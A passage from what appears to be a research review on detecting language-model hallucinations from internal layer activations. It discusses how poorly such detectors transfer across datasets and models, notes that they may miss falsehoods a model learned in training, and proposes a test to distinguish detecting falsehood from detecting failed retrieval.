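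For Structural Confidence, Yang, Huang and colleagues trained on a mixture of three datasets and also tested on TruthfulQA. The researchers describe the structural features as robust because the scores fell only slightly, but the scores started near 0.5 and had little room to fall.

Transferring a detector between models is even harder, because the useful layers differ. With TriLens, the most informative layer on SQuAD2.0 was layer 4 in Qwen, layer 11 in Llama and layer 2 in Gemma, but on TriviaQA it was the last layer or close to it in all three. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) measured which MLP layers respond most to factual words and found that these were layers 12 to 18 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but 20 to 26 in Mistral-7B. A rule such as "distrust answers that appear after layer 20" would therefore mean different things in different models.

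### Falsehoods that a model has learned

Even a detector that transferred perfectly could miss an error that the model learned in training, because a trajectory can show how readily the model retrieved an answer but not whether the training text was right. If enough of that text gave Seattle as the capital of Washington State, the model could retrieve "Seattle" just as it retrieves a fact, with a steep rise in the middle layers and a stable lead afterwards.

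The experiments hardly test this case. Jiang and colleagues included only facts that the model got right in at least one wording, which excludes facts it has consistently learned wrong. TriLens scores false answers supplied to the model, many of which may contradict what it has learned. MICE could learn from labelled examples that a model always misuses a certain tool, but that knowledge would come from the labels rather than from uncertainty in the layers' predictions.

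To test directly whether a detector identifies falsehood or only failed retrieval, researchers could collect false answers that a model gives however the question is worded, and pair each with a true answer of the same final probability. They would then use a detector trained on other questions to classify the answers as true or false. An AUROC that fell to about 0.5 would indicate that the detector had been identifying failed retrieval.
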